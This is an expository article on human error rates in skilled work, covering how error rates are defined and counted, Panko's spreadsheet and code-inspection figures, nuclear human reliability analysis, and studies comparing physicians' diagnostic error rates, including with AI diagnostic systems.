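# Human error rates in skilled work, and how engineers decide which error rates are acceptable

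## What a human error rate measures

Human error usually means a person's failure to do what a task calls for. According to NASA's *Human Error, Skilled Performance, and Safety*, even the most skilled professionals sometimes make errors on tasks they know well, because of how perception and thought work. The frequency of errors varies. Typists hit wrong keys, nurses give wrong doses, and operators close wrong valves, and in each trade somebody has to decide how many such errors are acceptable.

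Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely a person is to fail at a given task, so they can include the figure in risk assessments. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, date the first such analysis to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied errors in work on aircraft weapons systems. The nuclear power industry adopted the method in the 1970s. Published error rates range from less than 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. Part of that range comes from differences in how hard the work is, but a good deal of it arises because people divide the number of errors by different things.

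### What counts as an error

The 1980 draft of Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann's handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines an error as "merely an out-of-tolerance action", where the system sets the tolerance. Engineers still quote this definition. Swain and Guttmann chose the word "merely" deliberately, because they wanted to treat a person's error as neutrally as a valve that opens late. Blame gets in the way of finding the cause.

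On this definition, whether an action is an error always depends on the system's limits as well as on what the person does. An operator might answer an alarm in 2.3 seconds one day and 3.1 seconds the next. The slower response is an error if the plant needs an answer within three seconds, but if the plant allows more time, it is only normal variation. Tightening the limit therefore produces more errors from the same behavior. Green, in *Understanding Human "Error"*, asks readers to imagine a highway with lanes seven feet wide, for cars about six feet wide. A driver who drifts one foot from the center enters the next lane and so makes an error, though nobody would notice the same drift on an ordinary road. Either better drivers or wider lanes could reduce errors on that highway.

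Definitions of human error differ, so two observers could report different totals for the same shift even if they agree about everything that happened. The entry *human error* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, counts any discrepancy between what a person did or left out and what was "intended or required". Those two standards can give different results, because someone who sincerely follows the wrong procedure does what she intended but not what the job required. Definitions also differ on deliberate departures from procedure. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) separates violations from errors and describes them as usually well-meaning shortcuts. Swain and Guttmann do count the operator who ignores a procedure because he thinks his own way is better, and exclude only malice.

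Once the observers have settled what to count, the rate is a fraction:

error rate = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

An opportunity is an occasion when a person could make a particular error, such as striking a key, closing a valve or reading a label. Swain and Guttmann replaced the word "rate" with "probability" because some readers took a rate to be something per hour. Both terms are useful, because an error rate comes from a count, while a human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at one defined task under stated conditions, even if nobody has counted failures at that task.

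The denominator of an error rate, the number of opportunities for error, is harder to count than the errors themselves. For steps that someone skips or does wrongly, the opportunities are the steps in the procedure. But Swain and Guttmann also list extraneous acts, which are things a person does that the task doesn't call for, such as sitting on the edge of a control panel and tripping the reactor. Nobody can list the occasions on which an operator might have done that. Swain and Guttmann call such acts the weak link in human reliability analysis and admit that an analyst can often offer only a very broad range.

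### One typed report, four error rates

In an invented example, a typist produces a 1,000-word report of 50 sentences, or about 6,000 keystrokes including spaces and punctuation. The finished report contains six wrong characters, each in a different sentence.

| Opportunity | Number of opportunities | Number with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1 percent |
| Word | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6 percent |
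| Sentence | 50 | 6 | 12 percent |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 100 percent |

All four rates are correct. The typist can fairly claim to be 99.9 percent accurate, even though a client who ordered a clean report could fairly complain about the errors. A reader cannot convert one rate into another without knowing how the errors cluster. If all six errors had been in one garbled sentence, the rate per sentence would drop to 2 percent, but the rate per keystroke would not change.

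Real typing can be much worse. In *How do people type on mobile devices* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied text on their phones, with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3 percent. Such studies usually measure roughly the share of characters that would need fixing, so at that rate the 1,000-word report would contain about 140 wrong characters. The commonly quoted 1 to 5 percent for simple but non-trivial mental work is a rate per mental step, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per keystroke or per document.

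### Slips, lapses and mistakes

An error count combines all kinds of error. Psychologists classify errors by where they begin, which matters because different kinds have different remedies and are detected in different ways.

Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. It defines a slip as an action other than the one the person intended, such as pouring orange juice into a coffee cup instead of the glass beside it. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* groups slips with lapses, which are failures of memory, as when a person comes home to find the letter he meant to post still on the hall table. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong.

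*Reducing number entry errors* distinguishes slips, mistakes and violations with the example of someone entering expenses in a spreadsheet. If she knows the right number but presses the wrong keys, that is a slip. If she has picked up the wrong receipts and types their totals correctly, that is a mistake. If she pads the claim, that is a violation. All three can leave the same wrong number in the same cell, so nobody could tell from the cell which had happened.

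Skill can make some slips more likely, and Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. In his account, about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, in which a person whose attention is elsewhere does whatever they usually do in that place. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest that it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. A novice anxiously checking everything on his first day might well have avoided that error, though he would have made others.

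Swain and Guttmann compare a skilled worker's rare error to a good marksman's wild shot, and think it is usually pointless to tell such a person to be more careful. HSE similarly says that training is the key to avoiding mistakes but cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which are better addressed by designs that make them less likely or less harmful. It adds that some errors fit no single category, so any table that separates slips from mistakes depends partly on the judgment of whoever classified them.

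### Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based work

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, proposed sorting work into three levels according to how people control what they are doing.

People do skill-based work, such as driving a familiar road, without conscious attention, and they cannot fully explain how they do it. Norman gives an example of an error in this kind of work. He means to stop at the fish store, which is just off his usual route home, but drives home without buying any fish.

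In rule-based work, a person recognizes a situation and applies a rule they already know, of the form "if this, then that". A US Department of Energy handbook (DOE, 2009) describes a technician who knew that car tires take 32 to 35 pounds per square inch. The first time he had to fill a small temporary spare, which needs 55 to 60, he applied the rule for ordinary tires and filled it to 35.

In knowledge-based work, no rule covers the situation, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. A cook with no eggs and no table of substitutes, for example, has to think about what eggs do in a cake. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital*, a newly qualified nurse recalls that nobody had properly explained how to spread "when required" doses over 24 hours, so she worked it out herself and got it wrong.

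The three levels fit the earlier distinction fairly well. Slips and lapses belong to skill-based work, and mistakes belong to the other two levels.

The name "knowledge-based" misleads people, as DOE warns, because it does not refer to work by knowledgeable people. "Lack of knowledge" would be more accurate, since people enter this mode when they realize they do not know what to do. The name of a task is also a poor guide to its mode. DOE lists repetitive calculations under skill-based work and "performing an engineering calculation" under knowledge-based work. Rasmussen himself said that the boundary between skills and rules is not sharp and depends on the person's training and attention. An error rate for "calculating" is therefore close to useless unless it specifies who is calculating and how often they have done it before.

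DOE also gives the chance of error at each level: below 1 in 10,000 for skill-based work in ideal conditions, roughly 1 in 1,000 for rule-based work, and between 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 for knowledge-based work. It does not say what counts as one opportunity for error, which is presumably a single action. Although knowledge-based work has the highest error rate, DOE reports that it accounts for only 15 percent of all errors in the nuclear industry, against 25 percent for skill-based work and 60 percent for rule-based work.

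The difference arises because people do some kinds of work far more often than others. DOE puts about 90 percent of a person's daily activities at the skill-based level. If 90,000 of 100,000 actions are skill-based and fail 1 time in 20,000, they produce 4.5 errors. Nearly 10,000 rule-based actions failing 1 time in 1,000 produce about 10 errors, and 30 knowledge-based actions failing 1 time in 10 produce 3. The proportions are close to DOE's shares. Knowledge-based actions are the most likely to fail, but they account for the fewest errors because people seldom perform them.

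An error rate therefore cannot be calculated from the shares of different types of error. The nurses in the hospital study described sixteen slips and lapses and only five mistakes, a very different split from the nuclear one, but interviews about errors do not show how many doses were given correctly, which is needed to calculate a rate.

### Errors made, errors found, errors left

A count also depends on when somebody takes it. Go back to the typist, and suppose that she struck 30 wrong keys, noticed 24 of them as she went, and corrected those. Her error rate was 0.5 percent per keystroke. Her detection rate, the share of existing errors that a check finds, was 80 percent. Her residual error rate, the rate that remains after all checks and corrections, was 0.1 percent. The three hang together:

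residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

This holds only if every correction is right and none adds a new error. A second typist who struck 60 wrong keys and caught 54 would hand over an equally good report, so readers can't tell from the report alone which typist is more accurate.

Much confusion about human error comes from quoting one of these quantities as if it were another. The phone-typing study measured the errors left after correction. Norman's collection consists largely of slips that somebody noticed, and he observes that people never detect some slips. Accident statistics cover even fewer errors because, as Kelly and Boring point out, most errors have no consequence, and people catch many of the dangerous ones themselves or have a colleague or a safety system catch them. Swain and Guttmann argued for recording the harmless ones too. Their example of a no-cost error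 is an operator's coffee spilling on the floor when, with worse luck, it would have landed on the control panel.

The kind of error affects the chance of finding it. On Norman's account, people detect slips by comparing what happened with what they meant to happen. This comparison does not reveal a mistake, because what happened matches what they intended. According to *Reducing number entry errors*, more skilled users pay less attention to routine results and are more likely to miss an error. Detection rates vary at least as much as error rates do, and depend heavily on whether the checker has something reliable to compare the work with.

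### How researchers obtain error rates

Some researchers count errors in the field. Voska and O'Brien (1984), in *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, used the reports that US nuclear plants file after certain events. Such records are limited because they contain the errors that led to events and seldom include how many times the same job was done correctly.

Other researchers run experiments. Because they set the task, they can count both the errors and the opportunities for error exactly. But a volunteer copying sentences has little at stake and faces none of the interruptions of a working day.

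Simulators come closer to the job because real crews can face realistic emergencies in them. However, the crews know that something is about to go wrong, and measuring an error that happens once in thousands of attempts would take more sessions than anyone can run.

When there are no data, analysts ask experienced people to estimate the error rate. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) describes formal ways to do this for nuclear plants. For rare failures, these estimates are opinions that nobody can check against a count.

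The published tables rely more on expert judgment than they appear to. Swain and Guttmann said that most of the probabilities in their draft were either extrapolations from related tasks, some only marginally related, or their own best judgment. They called this regrettable and asked readers to treat the models built on those numbers as hypotheses. Three years later, Rasmussen complained of "premature attempts" to quantify human performance because predictions were urgently needed. HSE still lists giving a precise probability of human failure, usually a very low one, without stating assumptions or data sources as a common pitfall of risk assessment.

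## Where the figure of about 5 percent comes from

The figure of about 5 percent is better supported than those tables, because researchers arrived at it mostly by counting errors. The usual source is Raymond Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii who has spent about two decades gathering error counts from writing, programming and spreadsheet work.

Panko's range has changed. Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, gave 3 to 7 percent of statements for ordinary programming languages and called the range well established. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, gave one error in every 20 to 50 lines of code, and about one in 200 for simple acts such as flipping a switch. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, gives 1 to 5 percent for "simple but nontrivial cognitive actions", such as writing, calculating and composing program statements. Five percent was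 the middle of the first range and is the upper limit of the later ones.

Readers have still often treated the 5 percent figure as an average. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, describe a widely accepted view that about 5 percent of spreadsheet formulas are wrong and that this rate varies little from one spreadsheet to the next. They doubted both claims and set out to check them.

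The clearest version of Panko's scheme is in *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), which sorts work into three levels and gives each its own error rate.

| Level | Writing | Programming | Spreadsheets | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical action | Typing, spelling | Typing, parentheses | Typing, pointing to a cell | 0.2 to 0.5 percent |
| Complex thought | Sentence | Line of code | Formula | 2 to 5 percent |
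| Whole product | Document | Program module | Spreadsheet module | Practically all |

The third row follows from the second because a long document gives its writer hundreds of chances to make an error. The figure of 5 percent is the high end of the range in the middle row.

Panko took the agreement among the three kinds of work as strong confirmation. He wrote that if spreadsheet studies had found other rates, "the spreadsheet research would certainly be wrong". That argument relies heavily on the older numbers, most of which come from software.

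### Lines of code

In a code inspection, colleagues read a program line by line and record its defects. Panko supported his 2016 range with four industrial collections, which together cover about 10,000 inspections. The largest, from Edward Weller, has more than 6,000 inspections and a rate of 1.9 defects per hundred lines. His *Lessons from three years of inspection data* (1993) describes the inspection program for an operating system at the computer company Bull HN. The rate was 2.0 per hundred lines in the National Software Quality Experiment, a US effort to benchmark software, 3.2 at Cisco, and 3.7 at AT&T, where the data covered 2.5 million lines and eight releases.

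None of the four reaches 5 percent. What the inspectors counted is also in question, though it is fairly clear for two of the collections.

Don O'Neill ran the National Software Quality Experiment, and the consultancy Total Metrics (1999) published his summary of its first six years. Inspectors checked 788,459 lines and recorded 11,375 defects, or 1.4 per hundred lines. Only 1,854 of those were major, meaning that they affected how the program ran. That is 0.24 per hundred lines, about an eighth of the rate in Panko's table. Documentation errors made up 41 percent of all defects, departures from standards 20 percent, and logic errors about 8 percent. Most people who hear that a programmer gets one line in fifty wrong do not picture defects such as missing comments, though these may deserve fixing.

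The Cisco study, by the code-review software company Smart Bear, used an even broader definition of a defect. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the researchers counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. They calculated the rate from a random sample of 300 of the 2,500 reviews because they did not fully trust the defect records in their database. Reviewers found nothing in 61 percent of the sampled reviews. Most of the others yielded between 10 and 130 defects per thousand lines, so few reviews had a rate near the average of 32.

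AgileConnection's summary of the Smart Bear study, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*, treats defect density as a measure of how effective the reviewer was, not as a rate of human error. Density fell sharply once a reviewer had more than 200 lines to read, and it fell again when the reviewer hurried. A tired reviewer would have found fewer defects in the same code and so recorded a lower density.

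An inspection therefore counts the errors still in the code when its writer hands it over, minus those the inspectors miss. If the inspectors caught half, a count of 2 per hundred lines would mean that the code contained 4 per hundred. Before the inspection, the writer has usually corrected some errors, and the compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, has caught others, including, according to Panko, most misplaced parentheses. The count is therefore lower than the number of errors the programmer made. A broad definition of "defect" raises the count, and the published totals don't show which effect is larger.

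Error rates also vary with the stage of the work. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections*, which covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that defect density was highest in requirements documents and fell steeply as the work approached code.

The order of magnitude holds up reasonably well outside Panko's four collections. Horner and Symons report that studies over four decades have consistently found one to two observable errors per hundred lines of code, whatever the software is for. But they put even well-tested software at about one error per hundred lines, whereas Panko, citing a 1992 book by Putnam and Myers, reported 0.1 to 0.3 after several stages of testing. The two estimates differ by a factor of three to ten, most likely because the two sources count different things.

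### Bidding for a wall

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher knows the right answer. For the 1996 study, Panko wanted a task so simple that nobody could blame the errors on its difficulty or on a lack of accounting knowledge. He asked 72 business students majoring in information systems to build a spreadsheet for a bid on a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick.

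The customer could choose lava rock at $3 per cubic foot or brick at $2. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 per hour each, plus 20 percent for fringe benefits, and the bid had to include a 30 percent profit margin. The students took the task home in a sealed envelope and had 45 minutes. Most of them found it easy. The correct bids were $1,373 for brick and $1,685 for lava rock.

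Panko's own solution used 25 cells, so he counted 1,800 opportunities for error across 72 students. They made 30 errors, a rate of 1.7 percent per cell. But those errors fell in 27 spreadsheets, so 38 percent of the students would have sent the customer a wrong price. The students' spreadsheets generally had fewer than 25 cells, and Panko notes that dividing by the actual number would have given a somewhat higher rate.

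In eleven of the 30 errors, the student forgot that the crew had two people. This mistake halves the labor cost and lowers the brick bid from $1,373 to $998. Two decades later, Panko attributed the many omissions in a later run of the wall task to its wording, which packed crew size, days and hours into two short sentences and overloaded people's memory. Without those eleven errors, the 1996 rate would have been 1.1 percent. So the wording of one instruction accounts for more than a third of the error rate in an experiment meant to measure how often people make mistakes on an easy job.

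Taking the task home does not seem to have mattered much. Of ten other students who did it in a laboratory, three got it wrong.

### Fourteen experiments and what they counted

The error rate for the wall task is at the low end. Panko reports that an average of 3.9 percent of spreadsheet cells were wrong across fourteen laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone. This is probably the best single number supporting the claim of "about 5 percent", but it combines very different studies, as a selection from the list he published in 2000 shows.

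| Who did the work | What the researchers counted | Cells wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 14 experienced developers | Formulas, before any correction | 21 percent |
| 21 experienced developers | Formulas, before any correction | 9.3 percent |
| 88 undergraduates | Only formulas linking worksheets | 8 to 17 percent |
| 42 undergraduates | Finished spreadsheets | 5.6 percent |
| 102 undergraduates, wall task | Finished spreadsheets | 2.2 percent |
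| 17 business graduates with much experience, wall task | Finished spreadsheets | 1.1 percent |

The two groups of experienced developers had higher error rates than the undergraduates who handed in finished spreadsheets, but the middle column shows that their errors were counted differently. The researchers logged each error the developers made as it happened, even if they fixed it a second later. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) object in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* that some of these were essentially typing errors, and they warn against treating the rates as those of finished spreadsheets.

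Panko gave the 9.3 percent figure in 2000 for a study by Lerch, but in 1996 he had given 11.3 percent for the same study. Either might be right for some subset of the formulas, but someone who quotes only one cannot tell which subset.

Most of the people in these experiments were undergraduates, so the 5 percent figure may not apply to skilled people. On the wall task, students with at least 250 hours of development experience had half the error rate of undergraduates, but Panko reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The experienced group had only 17 members. At 25 cells each, they would have made about five errors in total, which is too few to show whether experience halves the rate or has no effect.

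Participants generally thought they had done well. In another of Panko's experiments, the developers' median estimate of the chance that their spreadsheet contained an error was 10 percent, but 86 percent of the spreadsheets had one. When he told the class this and asked who thought they were among the successful 14 percent, well over half raised their hands. The figure of 5 percent sounds too high to many people partly because they compare it with how often they think they make mistakes.

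Powell and colleagues have a more basic worry about all of these studies, which is that laboratory spreadsheets differ from the ones companies use. A company spreadsheet is typically large, and a team builds it over a long period and uses it repeatedly. In the laboratory, one person quickly builds something small and then hardly uses it. Repeated use gives people chances to notice errors and also to add new ones. In one experiment that Powell and colleagues cite, participants who went back to their own spreadsheets to try out different assumptions corrected 39 percent of their earlier mechanical errors, but they introduced so many new errors that the total went up. Laboratory rates could therefore be too high or too low for real work, and the experiments cannot show which.

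### Spreadsheets at work

Panko combined six sets of inspections of spreadsheets that organizations actually use. Of the 85 spreadsheets inspected, 94 percent contained errors. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, which took several days per spreadsheet.

The 94 percent is a rate per spreadsheet. Panko's 2016 table gives a rate per cell for only two studies, 1.2 percent in one and 2.2 and 2.5 percent for the two spreadsheets in the other, and he observes that these match what human error research predicts. The match looks closer because the 2016 table leaves two other rates blank. One is 0.4 percent, well below his range, from an audit of seven British tax spreadsheets that he included in his table from 2000. The other is 6.9 percent, the highest rate, from an audit by Lawrence and Lee.

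Much of the belief that about 5 percent of spreadsheet cells are wrong comes from a 2005 summary by Panko, which gave an average of 5.2 percent across 43 operational spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues checked the sources and found that 30 of the 43 came from a study by Lawrence and Lee, who had counted the cells on which auditors raised "issues" when they first saw a model, rather than errors. The developers then revised each model six times on average before it was complete. Without that study, the average dropped to 1.3 percent, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

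Estimates of the share of spreadsheets with errors are similarly loose. Panko listed 367 audited spreadsheets in 2000, and only 24 percent of them had errors. Most came from one British tax audit in which the inspectors reported an error only if it meant that more tax was due, and they found such errors in 11 percent. Panko preferred the audits from 1997 onward, where the share was 91 percent, because their methods were better. That preference is reasonable, but even those audits used different thresholds, and one counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if its results were off by at least 5 percent. Experienced auditors told Panko in 2003 interviews that about 5 percent of spreadsheets had *serious* errors. That figure has a different unit and meaning from the 5 percent this section is about.

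Powell and colleagues then ran their own audits, which are the best evidence available on errors in working spreadsheets. They collected 50 spreadsheets from consulting companies, a bank, an energy company, a state agency and other organizations, taking at most five from any one source. Their auditors were students and recent graduates who had used Excel at work and had about ten hours of training. The auditors followed a written eleven-step procedure, ran two checking programs, and reviewed all the formulas. The senior researchers then went over each audited workbook and decided which of the reported errors to count.

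They first counted anything that fitted one of six types of error, including risky practices such as typing a number directly into a formula. Then they counted only those they judged to give a wrong result.

| | All errors, including poor practice | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in error, out of 270,722 formulas | 4,855 (1.79 percent) | 2,353 (0.87 percent) |
| Separate errors | 483 | 281 |
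| Workbooks with at least one error | 47 of 50 (94 percent) | 43 of 50 (86 percent) |
| Workbooks with fewer than 2 percent of cells wrong | 46 percent | 68 percent |
| Highest rate in a single workbook | 28 percent | 17 percent |

Changing the definition halves the rate per cell. It was not always easy to decide which of the two columns a case belonged in. The researchers describe a workbook whose input section lists inflation at 4 percent while a formula uses 3.5 percent. They counted this as a wrong result, though they acknowledge that the answer may have been numerically correct.

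The rate also varies greatly between spreadsheets, so there is no constant human error rate for writing formulas. Roughly half the workbooks were below the average, and a few had extremely high error rates. Powell and colleagues suggest that the differences depend on the situation the spreadsheet models and on the developer's skill, though they could not separate the two with their data.

The average error in the table affected ten cells, because people write a formula once and copy it. Someone who gets a formula wrong and copies it down a column has made one error, but the auditors find ten bad cells. Dividing the number of separate errors by the total number of formulas lowers the rate to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. That is too low, because the total also includes copies. The right denominator is the number of formulas people composed, which the study does not give. If a typical formula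 was also copied into about ten cells, the rate per composed formula returns to 1 to 2 percent.

The audits probably understate the true rate. The auditors had no access to the people who built the spreadsheets, so they accepted formulas that looked suspicious but might have been correct. They also could not detect most wrong input data, or spreadsheets that correctly solved the wrong problem. The choice of spreadsheets could bias the rate in either direction. Pryor points out that in spreadsheet audits generally, an organization might submit its most important spreadsheets, on which people had taken the greatest care, or the ones it already suspected. Powell and colleagues asked for important spreadsheets that had been in use for some time, which would tend to favor the careful ones.

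Even so, only a large correction would raise 0.87 percent to 5. The audits undermine the 5 percent figure, but Panko's basic point still holds, since nearly every large spreadsheet contains errors and no study that examined the spreadsheets themselves has found errors to be rare.

### Other skilled work

People readily apply the 5 percent figure to pharmacists, laboratory technicians and data-entry clerks, who also do skilled, repetitive work. Panko's table of collections includes none of these trades. Their error rates have to come from counts of their own errors per prescription, sample or typed field.

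The spreadsheet studies offer some indirect evidence about typing numbers. In the wall experiment, Panko found no mistyped numbers in the 864 cells that held plain numbers. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.35 percent, which is below the 1 to 5 percent range and consistent with his row for mechanical actions. But the students were copying a few round numbers from a sheet of paper, which is easier than entering long account numbers all day, as a clerk does.

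Volunteers in the phone-typing study left 2.3 percent of characters wrong. That is within the 1 to 5 percent range, but it is at least four times the rate the scheme gives for mechanical actions such as typing. Small touch screens may explain much of the difference, and so may the fact that the volunteers had no reason to correct their errors.

Other rates fall outside the range of 1 to 5 percent. Panko's rate for flipping switches, one in 200, is below it, and so is the Department of Energy's rate for rule-based work. The department's rate for knowledge-based work is far above it. The department's figures are guidance, not counts of actual errors, so they don't refute Panko. But they suggest that the range covers a fairly narrow band of tasks, in which the person has to think a little but already knows how to proceed.

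### Before or after correction

Five percent is therefore the upper end of a range for one kind of step, composing a sentence, a formula or a line of code. The studies behind it counted errors at different stages. Lerch's experienced users had not yet had a chance to fix their formulas, and Lawrence and Lee's auditors were looking at first drafts. The students who did the wall task handed in work they considered finished, and the spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited had been in use for some time. The rates fall roughly in that order, from about 10 percent to about 1 percent, although the tasks and definitions also differed.

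The relevant end of that sequence depends on the purpose. For estimating how many formulas are wrong in a spreadsheet already in use, a reasonable starting point is near 1 percent of formulas, with wide variation. The first group, where the rate for experienced people was well above 5 percent, is a better starting point for designing software to catch errors as people type.

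## How difficulty and working conditions change the error rate

Whether an error rate falls inside the 1 to 5 percent range depends heavily on the task and the working conditions. Engineers call conditions such as time pressure, poor lighting and lack of training performance shaping factors. Some of these factors at most double the chance of error. Difficulty can raise it far more, and on hard enough problems skilled people are wrong more often than they are right.

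### Twenty conditions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has compiled evidence on these conditions from plant records, simulator sessions, laboratory experiments and expert judgment, in nuclear work and other fields. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra) sorts this evidence by twenty conditions. Three of them set a starting error probability, and the other seventeen multiply it.

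| Use | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Set the starting probability | Familiarity of the situation; completeness and reliability of the information; complexity of the task |
| Multiply it (workplace) | Access and habitability; visibility; noise; temperature; resistance to movement |
| Multiply it (equipment) | How clearly the system shows its state; displays and controls; tools and parts |
| Multiply it (organization) | Staffing; procedures; training and experience; teamwork; work process |
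| Multiply it (demands on the person) | Interruption and multitasking; mental fatigue; time pressure and stress; physical demands |

When working conditions multiply the error rate, the number of errors they add depends on the starting rate. Suppose fatigue doubles the chance of error. An operator who fails once in 10,000 attempts at a familiar action will fail twice in 10,000 when tired, an increase few people would notice. An operator who fails to diagnose an unfamiliar fault one time in ten will fail one time in five. Fatigue therefore adds a thousand times as many errors per attempt to the diagnosis as to the familiar action.

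In a 2018 presentation, *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, Xing and Chang described the data an analyst would ideally have. The same people would repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, and then in every other possible context. Even if each of the twenty conditions could only be good or bad, there would be just over a million contexts (2²⁰), and a thousand repetitions in each would take about a billion trials. Real data come from different fields, in different formats and with varying detail, so analysts have to generalize from them. They can't assume that two conditions that each double the error rate will together quadruple it. Xing and colleagues collect evidence on combinations of conditions separately.

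They also concede that many older estimation methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. The NRC released the final version of the compilation, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July.

### Hard diagnoses

Medical diagnosis provides recent evidence on how difficulty affects error rates. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that compared an AI diagnostic system with physicians on simulated cases. On complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians were right 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, while the AI system was right 83 percent of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System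 Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, describes how the simulation works. The physician reads two or three sentences about a patient, then types questions or orders tests in a chat window. A language model with the full case file answers only what the physician asks. If the published case does not include a test, the model makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case, so that a blank answer won't reveal which questions or tests won't lead to the diagnosis. The physician then commits to one diagnosis.

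Another language model then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged. An answer that names the right general category of disease but the wrong cause or site gets 3, which counts as an error. As in Swain and Guttmann's definition, what counts as an error depends on the tolerance, and a looser one would have lowered the physicians' error rate. The scoring seems sound, since physicians at Microsoft who independently graded 112 of the diagnoses disagreed with the model about only five, and thought it too strict on four of those.

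Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, who made 764 diagnoses across 56 recent cases. The researchers did not let them look anything up, because the original cases are online.

| Who and what | References allowed | Cases diagnosed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalists, hard cases (2025 paper) | No | 80 percent |
| The most accurate of the 21 | No | 59 percent |
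| Physicians, hard cases (2026 study) | No | 78 percent |
| Physicians, hard cases (2026 study) | Yes | 64 percent |
| Physicians, more typical emergency cases (2026 study) | Not stated | 53 percent |

If the two groups in the 2026 study were comparable, references prevented nearly a fifth of the errors on hard cases, so most of the errors did not come from lacking a fact the physician could look up. The error rate on the more typical emergency cases was 11 percentage points lower than on the hard cases if the physicians who saw the emergency cases had references, and 25 points lower if they did not.

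These rates are a poor guide to how often a family doctor misdiagnoses an ordinary patient. The journal chooses cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. In ordinary practice a generalist would send many of them to a specialist. Nori and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the whole range. The study therefore measured skilled general practitioners near or beyond the limits of their skill. The US Department of Energy's error rate for knowledge-based work, where no known rule fits, was between 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, and every group in the table had a higher rate.

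The unit is also very different from Panko's. A diagnosis is a finished product, like a whole spreadsheet, and the 21 physicians asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests to reach one. If all of those roughly 14 choices had to be right, and each was equally likely to be wrong, an 80 percent error rate per case would correspond to about 11 percent per choice. Requiring every choice to be right is too strict, since a doctor can recover from a wasted test. Still, the gap between 5 percent and 80 percent comes partly from counting different units. Even 11 percent is more than twice the top of Panko's range.

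### Problems that suggest a wrong answer

Cases from the same journal differ greatly in difficulty. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, looked at 20 of the journal's published case challenges, in which readers of its website choose from a list of answers. The share of readers who chose wrongly ranged from 37 percent on the easiest case to 91 percent on the hardest. It is uncertain who the readers were, but the variation was in the cases.

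The 9 percent accuracy is worse than blind guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time with ten options and more often with fewer. Something in that case must have drawn readers toward a wrong answer.

Simple problems can also have this effect. Panko repeats a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? About half of people immediately say ten cents. The answer is five cents, because the bat then costs $1.05, for a total of $1.10. Anyone who gets it wrong could easily do the arithmetic, so schemes that predict the error rate from the number of steps or the knowledge required fit this problem poorly.

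Panko's explanation, which follows Kahneman's, is that people quickly solve an easier problem in place of the one they were given, without noticing. They are as confident in the wrong answer, ten cents, as they would be in a correct one. Even people who answer correctly have usually thought of ten cents first and then checked it.

### Following procedures and diagnosing faults

Nuclear operators do both routine work and difficult diagnosis in the same control room, so their simulator records ought to show how much diagnosis adds to the error rate. The NRC keeps such records in its SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) database, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute runs a similar collection, HuREX.

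Estimating error rates from these databases is difficult because each simulated emergency has its own mixture of conditions, so there may be few attempts under any one mixture. *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs* (human error probabilities), an exploratory project by University of Maryland researchers, used Bayesian statistics, which combine new counts with an earlier estimate. In an invented example, an analyst starts with an estimate of 1 percent and gives it as much weight as 100 attempts with one failure. If simulator crews then fail 2 times out of 50, the raw rate is 4 percent, but the combined estimate is 3 failures in 150 attempts, or 2 percent. With so few simulator attempts, the result depends heavily on the earlier estimate.

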